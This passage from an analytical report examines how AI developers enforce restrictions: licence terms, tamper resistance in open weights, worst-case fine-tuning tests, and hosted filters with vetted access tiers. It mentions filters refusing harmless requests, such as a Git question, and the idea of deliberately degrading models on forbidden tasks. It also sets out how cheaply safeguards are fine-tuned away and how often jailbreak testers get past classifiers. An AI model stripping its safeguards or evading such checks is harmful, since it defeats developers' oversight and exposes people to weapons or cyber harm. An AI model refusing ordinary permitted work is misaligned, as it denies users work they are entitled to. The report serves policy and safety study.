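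Developers' behaviour fits the pessimistic view. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, even though people were openly using image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that offered this, but as a public official enforcing the law. Meta tried copyright takedown notices in 2023 to remove unofficial copies of Llama, then gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices. Developers may doubt that they would win, but they also have little money to gain from suing, and every other user would learn from a public defeat that the terms are unenforceable.

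Henderson and Lemley do not entirely regret this, because they want legislatures to decide which uses of AI are illegal and worry that companies use their terms to suppress competition and criticism. Midjourney, an image-generation company, once warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You". It removed the passage after complaints from researchers who were testing for such infringement. OpenAI's current policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing", a ban that could discourage useful research as well as attacks.

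### Three replies

Better drafting would solve part of the problem. Chae and colleagues want developers to replace ordinary open-source licences for open-weight models with licences that contain the use policy, so that a user cannot accept the model without the rules. This would remove the conflict between Qwen's licence and Alibaba's policy and help show that users agreed to the rules. It would not make weights copyrightable or bind someone who finds a copy without the licence. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that the developer would still often have no practical way to see how people use the model.

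McDuff and colleagues focus on that last difficulty. They write that tools for finding violations are "severely lacking" and propose more work on fingerprints that identify a model, watermarks that identify its output, and public forums where people can report violations. These measures would raise p, the chance that someone detects and punishes a breach, but mostly for uses that leave public traces. A watermark might connect a fake news article to a particular model, but it cannot reveal an attack plan that never leaves the attacker's laptop. McDuff and colleagues warn that without better tools, developers may deliberately make their models perform badly at forbidden tasks, which would replace a contractual restriction with a technical one.

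Contract terms may be powerful even if their legal basis is weak. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) agrees that copyright law does not protect weights, but argues that companies already use contracts to recreate the exclusive control that copyright does not give them. This is plausible for cautious companies. A bank's lawyers, for example, will usually tell it to obey a doubtful clause because a dispute would cost more than the forbidden use is worth. The same reasoning does not apply to an anonymous harasser, who does not ask a lawyer.

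Legislators can also back a contractual promise with public law. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to make content from their systems identifiable. If they license a system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the content identifiable. A developer that learns of a violation has 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the company must then stop using the system. Enforcement therefore doesn't depend only on the developer's willingness to sue, but the developer must still discover the violation.

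### ChatBIT and Llama's ban on military use

In June 2024, Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on a Llama model. Some of the researchers worked at the Academy of Military Science, the main research institution of the People's Liberation Army. They fine-tuned a version of Llama with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 military dialogues, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. They hoped ChatBIT would eventually help with intelligence analysis, strategic planning, training and command decisions.

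Llama's policy banned using the model for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", as well as espionage, according to GZERO Media. Earlier in 2024, Meta had cited this kind of policy when a US government agency asked about the risks of open models.

Reuters reported on the paper on 1 November 2024, about five months after it came out. A Meta executive told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". But Meta had few ways to enforce the policy because the models were public, according to Daily Maverick's version of the story (2024).

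Meta knew the names and employers of the people involved only because the researchers had published their work. Most developers learn less than this about a breach. A military laboratory that kept its chatbot secret would not have been exposed in the press.

Even with this evidence, Meta had little prospect of a remedy. It had no account to suspend, and the researchers could ignore any demand to delete their copy. To win in court, Meta would have had to show that they had agreed to its terms or that it owned a copyright in the weights. It would also have had to establish which terms applied, since news reports disagree about whether the model was the first Llama or Llama 2, which had different licences. Even then, it would have needed a court that could enforce a judgment against Chinese military researchers. In the deterrence condition, p was high after publication, but L, the penalty, was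 close to zero.

Meta does not appear to have sued anyone. In Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a spokesperson calls the role of a single outdated model "irrelevant", given how much China was already investing in AI. Meta had an obvious interest in playing down the matter, but it may be right about the harm. Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta’s AI Technology for Military Purposes* reports that the researchers' own tests put ChatBIT at around 90 per cent of the ability of GPT-4, then a leading American model. TechRadar's *Chinese researchers repurpose Meta's Llama model for military intelligence applications* reports that some analysts doubted it could handle complex military work, because 100,000 dialogues is very little training data. There is no public evidence that the Chinese military ever used ChatBIT in operations.

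Soon after the Reuters story, Meta changed its rules to let the US military and its contractors use Llama. The timing suggests a connection, though Meta may already have been planning the change. The old ban had restrained American contractors, which have lawyers and valuable relationships with Meta, more than it had restrained the Chinese researchers. The following year, RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, still described enforcing the military ban as a challenge.

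### When the customer is the government

The US government is not an ideal party to a contract, even though it is easy to find and can afford to pay damages. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains that the government has powers no ordinary customer has. It can order changes to the work and can end most contracts "for convenience", which means whenever it likes, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong.

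If the developer and the government disagree during a contract, the developer usually has to keep working. Under the Contract Disputes Act, which covers ordinary federal contracts, a supplier files a claim and continues to perform while it waits for a decision. The remedy is usually money. A later payment can compensate a builder who disagrees with the army about the price of concrete, but it is a poor remedy for an AI developer whose dispute is about surveillance. If an agency uses a model to monitor people in a way that the contract forbids, and a judge agrees with the developer two years later, the surveillance has already happened, and the developer may have lost no money that the government could repay.

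Some AI agreements have even fewer standard protections. Congress lets the Department of War use "other transaction" agreements, which are meant to attract companies that find ordinary procurement too slow and burdensome. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement of this type, worth up to $200 million. The Contract Disputes Act and the standard clauses of ordinary federal contracts don't apply to other transaction agreements. The two sides can write in similar procedures but don't have to. A developer that forgets to negotiate a dispute process may have to work out its rights after a dispute has begun.

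An agency may also have no direct contract with the developer. It can buy a system from a contractor that has built the model into its own product, as the US military has done with Claude through the software company Palantir. The developer's restrictions then depend on its contract with the contractor and on the contractor's contract with the agency. If the second contract leaves out a restriction and the agency violates it, the developer may have a claim against the contractor but none against the agency.

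The developer could try to withdraw its system, but Tillipman notes that this would end the permitted uses too, and that by then the forbidden use has already occurred. Withdrawal may also be impossible. She cites a report in *The Washington Post* that if Anthropic told the armed forces to stop using Claude, the administration would use its powers to keep the system until it had a replacement.

Some proposed terms would make a supplier give up in advance the option of ending a licence because it objects to a lawful use, however harmful. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for civilian agencies, drafted such a clause as part of the US administration's push for "any lawful use" terms. Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, quote it as requiring an "irrevocable" licence for any lawful government purpose.

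A developer can still refuse to renew its contract or complain in public, and an agency that needs the developer's next model has some reason to avoid that. The threat is weaker if a competitor is ready to supply the agency instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that he expected at least one rival to offer the government whatever it wanted.

### What promises do better than locks

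A contract can prohibit a harmful use even when a filter cannot distinguish it from a harmless one. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing email, which tricks people into revealing a password or sending money but can be word for word the same as a harmless message. If the fraud is discovered later, investigators can use evidence that was not available to the filter, such as the website the email led to.

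A contract can also require people to do things. Anthropic's rules for high-risk uses, which include decisions about housing, require a qualified person to review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI was involved. A manager who takes the tenant-screening firm's legal duties seriously might get an employee to think about the application, whereas software could only make her click a button marked "reviewed".

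Large companies have more reason than most to keep such promises. They have assets and a reputation to lose, and they usually employ staff to check that colleagues follow the rules. If a company has built its products around one developer's model, losing access could also cost it far more than any damages it had to pay.

The developer can also use the contract to make detection more likely, by requiring the customer to keep records and let an auditor inspect them, even if the model runs on the customer's own computers. In the first section's example, a p of more than 2.5 per cent was enough to deter the company. If the developer audits one customer in ten each year, an audit uncovers half of all breaches, and the developer can prove 60 per cent of those, then audits alone give a p of 3 per cent. An audit works only if the customer lets the auditor in and has not hidden the records, so it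 suits a bank better than an intelligence agency.

Promises are also quick to make. A lawyer can draft a clause in a day, and a host can apply it to all its customers soon after. OpenAI announced its latest rules on 21 October 2026 and brought them into force on 20 November. The US armed forces, by contrast, took about 14 years to fit locks to their nuclear weapons in Europe. Few technical locks on AI take nearly that long, but a developer that discovers a new dangerous use can still forbid it while its engineers work out how to block it.

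## Restrictions built into the model's weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can publish a filter with them, but the filter is a separate program and nobody has to run it. A technical lock on an open-weight model therefore has to be in the weights themselves. This is difficult because the numbers that make the model refuse a request are mixed up with the numbers that let it write and reason, and anyone who has the weights can change any of them.

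Suppose a developer wants to publish a general-purpose model that will not help anyone make a biological weapon. It can train the finished model to refuse such requests. It can also train the model so that the refusal, or a gap in its knowledge, is hard to undo. Or it can keep the dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

Developers of AI models for biology have mostly chosen to leave dangerous material out of the training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, including people. Developers of general-purpose language models more often train them to refuse dangerous requests.

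### Why refusal alone is weak

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. A much shorter stage, fine-tuning, then teaches it how to respond to requests and which ones to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" to a model's abilities, which mostly stay intact underneath.

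Someone who has such a model therefore doesn't have to teach it any biology. They only have to change its habit of refusing, which takes little further training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

Refusal training still does some good. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who do not modify the weights, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, who can. A refusal may stop an ordinary user who asks a dangerous question on impulse. But a more persistent user can download a copy that somebody else has unlocked, as with copy-protected films.

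### Making a restriction harder to undo

Tamper resistance is how much further training or other alteration a model's built-in restriction can survive. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen recent attempts at greater tamper resistance into two groups. "Anchoring" defences are meant to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. "Self-destruction" defences let the model learn it, but are meant to make the model lose its general abilities in the process.

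Self-destruction works on the same principle as the later PALs, which disable a weapon if someone tampers with the lock. In the condition C + pL > sB, anchoring raises C, the cost of getting past the lock, while self-destruction lowers s, the chance of ending up with a working model.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well restrictions of this kind withstand tampering. It covered 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights each, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 to which other researchers had added a defence. The team subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering, from harmless fine-tuning that might weaken the safeguards by accident to deliberate attempts to remove them. For each model and kind of tampering, they searched automatically for the settings that weakened the safeguards most. They counted only settings that lowered the model's score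 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10 per cent, because a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker.

The researchers then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0, for no help, to 1, for full and specific help. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. CRL and TAR were the two most effective defences, but neither worked well.

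| Version of Llama 3 | Harm score after the worst tampering | General test score before any tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| With CRL | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| With TAR | 0.76 | 0.18 |

CRL, which is designed to disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped mainly against accidents. After harmless fine-tuning, the average harm score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. TAR, which trains the model against simulated tampering, lowered the worst score somewhat, but the model lost more than half of its general ability before anyone had tampered with it. Few developers would accept such a large loss for so little protection. About 8 of the 27 points lost came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

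The team got similar results when they themselves built seven defences into three models. Against a deliberately weakened attack, however, a defence called Booster cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers had tuned it. These methods may therefore protect a model from careless or half-hearted tampering, even if they do little against someone who has the model and is determined to alter it. Hossain and colleagues concentrated on small models, but in preliminary tests two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion weights, were just as easy to tamper with.

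Developers of a defence usually report better results than outside researchers find. Casper and colleagues observe that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers test them, the best defences last only several hundred steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Zloczower and colleagues found that most current defences delay malicious fine-tuning but do not prevent it if the person who has the model keeps training it.

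*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) introduces a defence called PATCHER, which repeatedly simulates a long attack and trains the model to stay safe under it. Its main result is that PATCHER cuts the rate of successful attacks by 53 to 68 per cent compared with the next best method, but these figures all come from one of the three collections of harmful examples used in the attacks. On one benchmark, a PATCHER-trained model attacked with that collection gave harmful answers 18 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for a model with ordinary safety training. The defence barely helped against another collection, where the figures were 71 and 76 per cent, and whoever holds the model, rather than its developer, chooses which examples to use.

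Two later papers address different versions of the problem. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) assumes that the provider keeps a small, safety-critical part of the model protected, for example by encryption, and it excludes attacks that replace or bypass that part. This may be a sensible way to distribute a model, but it is not a fully open release. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether a developer can stop people from teaching a released model a new ability.

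### Leaving the dangerous material out

The most durable restrictions so far come from pretraining. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on all of the text and the others on a version without most of the material on "dual-use" biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons.

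The researchers designed a two-stage filter. First, a simple program searched each document for terms from a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the dangerous subjects. Around 92 per cent of the documents passed this check and went straight into the training data. A small AI classifier then read the remaining documents and separated those on dangerous subjects from ordinary biology.

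For the main part of training, the team skipped the second stage and dropped every document that the blocklist had flagged, about 8 per cent of the total. For the last part, which used more specialised text, a strict version of the filter again dropped everything flagged, and a milder version dropped only what the classifier confirmed, about 5 per cent. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train a model, so the extra computation is no great obstacle.

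The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test about harmless biology that is closely related to dangerous knowledge. They did not test whether the models could help someone make a weapon. A model can game WMDP-Bio by choosing the longest answer, which gets 46 per cent of the questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among the four options. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model assessed each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

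The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this training substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier defences, which developers apply after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not undo the effect of filtering either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the earlier defences, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

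The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that standard tests might miss some side effects, since the filter also removed a lot of harmless text. Their models were also weaker than the best models of the same size, so the result may not hold exactly for commercial models.

The main limit of filtering training data is that the model can still use information it is given later. Filtered models answered questions about dangerous subjects well when given a passage that contained the answer. Someone who has the model can therefore supply some of what the filter removed by giving it the relevant papers or connecting it to a search tool. Circuit breaking helped to prevent this, but fine-tuning undid that protection.

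It is unclear how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the information with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model with no background in a subject may use sources poorly on difficult tasks, as a person would, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It seems to work for precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, which appears in only a small part of the training data. It has done little to prevent toxic language, which a model can learn from almost any part of the data. Filtering is hard to apply to computer security because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Even in biology, the results depend on the details of the filter. Casper and colleagues note that filtering proved ineffective in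 gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

A finer filter can reduce how much useful text a developer discards. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted material often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, so its method removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document. The paper also reports that most leading AI companies already do some basic filtering.

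In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with active suppression. While a model was learning from the filtered text, they periodically trained it to get worse at predicting some of the documents they had removed. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, then measured how much further training the model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. A model with about 1 billion weights needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression, about 20 times as many.

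The advantage was only threefold for the smallest model, so suppression may work even better on large ones. But a model with 1 billion weights is tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue. The model's general performance hardly declined, although it became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. A developer who suppressed knowledge of dangerous viruses could expect similar damage to neighbouring fields.

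### Resistance as an amount of work

Researchers know of no permanent restriction in a model's weights, so they measure tamper resistance by the steps, tokens or computing time it takes to remove a restriction. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and developers can only hope to make this "sufficiently onerous".

The number of training tokens a lock withstands is hard to interpret unless we know how the researchers decided that it had failed. Filtering held up against 300 million tokens of further training in *Deep Ignorance*, but filtering alone failed after 100,000 in *DETER*. The two studies covered different subjects and model sizes, and O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted text. Both amounts of further training are also small compared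 with the original training. The 300 million tokens are about 0.06 per cent of the original training tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, and the 2.09 million in *DETER* are about 0.01 per cent.

Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took longer, about 17 hours on two powerful chips, but were still very cheap compared with training a model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands.

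They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP tests and the accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material would require rarer expertise. This may well stop a lone amateur, but not a state laboratory that already employs the experts. Anyone who did assemble such a collection could also share it as easily as an unlocked model.

The cost is also low for at least one of the most capable open-weight models. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, summarises Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so an independent estimate would be useful. If the figure is right, the lock would be barely enough to deter the anonymous user in this report's first example, who stood to gain $1,000, unless someone had already shared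 an unlocked copy. It would not deter the company in the same example, which stood to gain $50,000.

A PAL can be much stronger than a lock in the weights because someone outside the weapon holds the key, while an open-weight model works without anyone's permission. A modern PAL also limits the number of attempts. If fine-tuning ruins a copy of a model, the possessor can delete it and start again with a fresh one, which a thief with one stolen bomb cannot do. This weakens self-destruction as a defence because the chance of success, s, grows with every attempt. If each attempt independently had a one in ten chance of working (an invented figure), the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 88 per cent. Since the developer cannot recall the model either, a lock in the weights only slows a possessor who thinks the result is worth the work.

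Filtering follows one of the principles Bellovin found in PALs, that the vital secret must not be inside the device. The dangerous knowledge is not in the weights, so someone who has the model cannot extract it by studying them. But a PAL code is kept secret by the headquarters that holds it, whereas much of the biology that a filter removes is in published papers.

### Testing the model without its lock

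A developer that expects someone determined to eventually remove the lock can estimate how much harm would follow before publishing the weights. It can train a private copy to be as dangerous as possible, measure what that copy can do, and publish the original weights only if the result is tolerable.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous an adversary could make it by training it further (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The team assumed the adversary had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss as such an adversary might, to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They then compared it with o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, and with open-weight models from other companies.

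OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first was whether an adversary could raise the model to "High" capability, the level at which it could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach this level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public but would not substantially advance them, and this helped OpenAI decide to release it.

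This approach has a big advantage over a lock because the developer's decision doesn't depend on an estimate of how long the safeguards will last. Its weakness is that testers can find only the dangers their methods bring out. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small collections of training data and simple tools, and they acknowledge that a different approach might have drawn out more of the model's capabilities. An adversary who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can also combine it with techniques invented after OpenAI tested it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under tampering as an unsolved problem.

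If developers compare each new model only with those already available, they can truthfully report that each release adds little risk, even as the total risk keeps rising. For example, if every new model were a hypothetical 3 per cent more capable than the last, capability would double after 24 releases. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend also assessing absolute risk. They warn that even small open-weight models may eventually reach High capability, and that releasing them safely would then require new methods, such as better tamper resistance, and a society better prepared for attacks.

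Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release. Others have since described ways to decide what to publish. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which discusses its Inkling models, Thinking Machines Lab considers both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, and recommends releasing models in stages. The company is also studying whether it can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, which is the aim of filtering. In December, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had published a framework that may restrict some future releases.

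Tse and colleagues want to require worst-case testing before any open release of a leading model. They propose a green zone for models that developers can publish in full, a yellow zone for staged or restricted release, and a red zone where release stops. A model would have to pass the test even after being altered, so a developer might be able to host a model safely but still have to keep its weights private.

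Z.ai, which helped to write this framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners evaluated it first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. According to Vonk, Anthropic then found that GLM-5.3 could build a complete attack on a known flaw in part of Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly about five months earlier, managed 56. Z.ai evidently considered this level of ability acceptable in a model that anyone could download. Anthropic's caution gave defenders some months to prepare, but it could not keep the ability from the public once another developer chose to release a model that had it.

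## Restrictions enforced by hosting the model

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers doesn't have to rely on restrictions built into the weights. Customers send their requests to the developer, which can check, refuse or record each one, or close the customer's account. Bellovin's lesson from PALs was to find a path that every use must take and put the block there, and every use of a hosted model passes through the developer's servers.

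### What happens to a request

Suppose companies hire a small security firm to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses. An employee of the firm asks a hosted model to examine a client's login page and write a program that exploits any flaw in it.

The first check takes place when the firm opens an account. An ordinary account may need little more than an email address and a payment card. In April 2025, OpenAI began checking identity documents for organisations, but the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that this verified the organisation, not each user.

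The model may refuse a request because of its training, or a separate filter may block it. If the model starts to answer, a filter can scan the answer as it appears and cut it off. The host can store the exchange so that software and staff can later look for patterns across many requests, and it can suspend the account if they find misuse.

| Step | When it acts | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
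| Account and identity checks | Before the first request | A real person who lies about the purpose |
| The model's own refusal | Before the answer | A request the model misjudges |
| Filter on the request | Before the answer | A request that looks harmless |
| Filter on the answer | During the answer | Whatever the model has already sent |
| Logging and review | After the answer | Misuse that nobody spots in time |
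| Suspension | After one misuse, before the next | Someone who opens a new account |

The last two steps happen after the model has answered, but sometimes before any harm is done. A fraudster can send out a phishing email within a minute of receiving it. Building a weapon takes much longer, so a host that finds the conversation a week later may still have time to call the police.

### The developer as key-holder

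When the developer hosts the model, the security firm never has the weights. It cannot run the model without the filters, and it can train away the model's refusals only as far as the developer's fine-tuning tools allow. The developer can change the rules for every customer at once. It also gives permission one answer at a time, so it can withdraw that permission between two requests, whereas a headquarters that has sent out a PAL code depends on the crew to lock the weapon again. OpenAI limited its 2026 military deployment to the cloud, where it keeps control of its safeguards.

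This can happen fast, as a case from June 2026 shows. Three days after Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The company announced the same day that it had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying. It presumably could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals, which again suggests that a host learns little from an ordinary account check.

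Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic later restored access. Whether or not the order was justified, nobody could have carried it out on a model whose weights were already public. The host controlled its customers' access to the models, but a government with power over the host could force it to cut off that access.

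### How well the filters work

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) give unusually detailed results for their filter system, which is meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A detector called a probe, which uses very little compute, monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model assesses the whole exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it.

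The team tested the system by offering rewards to people who could get past it. Participants had to find a single method for extracting detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an answer from an unprotected model. A method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The team had tested three other designs in much the same way.

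| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Running cost (older system = 100) | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate filters for requests and answers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that assesses request and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 5 in 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

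Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. The one high-risk method took 30 hours to find, and no method worked on all eight questions. This is a strong result, but one success is too few to rank the systems precisely, and chance alone could explain the differences between the last three rows. The participants also may not have included the most dangerous attackers. Experts outside the reward programme found methods that worked broadly against the third system, although this required a lot of effort and automated tools.

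The team also measured success rates on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information. These attacks succeeded about 1.4 per cent of the time against the probe alone. A recorded attack cannot adapt to a new defence, so a live attacker might do better.

A real customer also risks being caught, which the test did not measure. Thirty hours of forbidden requests would leave a conspicuous record, and the host might close the account before the customer found a method that worked. Under the delay test, the filter provides both the alarm and some of the delay, as long as somebody responds to the alarm.

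Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block any. It would have refused 0.05 per cent of them. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the share of wrong refusals could be lower. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, reported that its filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues compare the two figures, which probably overstates the improvement. On their own measure, the older system refused 0.073 per cent, so the new one refuses about a third fewer.

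The fall in cost is much clearer. The 2025 filters added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. If the new system costs 3.5 per cent as much as those filters, it adds less than 1 per cent, though the older systems in the two papers may not be identical. Few hosts can plausibly say they cannot afford a filter at that price.

An average refusal rate is a poor guide to how often a specialist will be refused, because a virologist may trigger a weapons filter every day and an accountant may never do so. Filters that cover more subjects also block more requests. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic expected the safeguards on Fable 5, which covered cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry, to intervene in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Customers complained about how often the safeguards blocked harmless science questions.

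Filters sometimes block requests for no obvious reason. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (April 2026), Helton described asking Anthropic's programming tool to look for interesting patterns in some new settings for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The tool refused, citing restrictions on cyber content.

Anthropic has since loosened its safeguards to let customers use Fable to find software flaws, though not to write programs that exploit them. It says in *Made with Fable 5.1* that programmers will have about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards than they had with Fable 5. Part of that reduction comes from the rule change, so it doesn't prove that the filter has become more accurate.

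### One model with two sets of safeguards

A host can also set different restrictions for different customers. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it describes as the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so the company offers it to all users. Customers have to apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

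Fable's safeguards often send a flagged question to another model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that in most of its applications, flagged questions about cybersecurity go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged questions about biology go to Opus 5. The security firm's employee might therefore get a weaker answer instead of none. A false alarm then does less harm to an honest customer, and a malicious one still doesn't get the best model's help.

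If the firm needs more than that, it can apply for one of three levels of access described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Level | Who can apply | What it is for | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised break-ins and writing tools for them | 75 | Two weeks |
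| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

The firm would need Red Team access, and separate approval because it works for clients. A small firm without a recognised accreditation must show that it registered as a business at least a year ago, that it advertises testing services and that at least two of its testers hold suitable certificates. It must also provide a recent document, such as a client reference. The person applying may have to show a passport or similar document and take a live selfie.

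OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which its current application page calls Daybreak. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that it launched in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added further levels for people who do more to prove that they work in cyber defence. Individuals go through a government ID check. Since 1 September they have also had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, which is much harder to steal than a password. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members who don't comply go back to the standard level of access. Both companies check who the customer is and what they want to do, but Anthropic's published rules are more specific about what evidence it accepts. OpenAI describes its decision as a judgement about identity,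 risk and intended use.

The host can enforce some of these conditions itself. If a Red Team customer adds a 76th user, for example, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. But the host has to rely on what customers say about their purpose. Anthropic asks some applicants to confirm that somebody with authority over the target system has approved each test in advance, but it cannot contact every target to check. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* requires the customer to guarantee that its application is true and allows only "legitimate, defensive, and authorized" security work. Someone with a genuine certificate and a clean record can still attack a former employer. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks will not prevent all misuse.

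Vetting still makes the promise stronger. In the first section's table, a contract could not deter the anonymous user because nobody would find them. A tester whose passport is on file is easy to find and could lose their career. The possible penalty is also larger than under OpenAI's ordinary business terms, because the addendum is exempt from the usual cap on what a customer owes.

### What a host cannot see or stop

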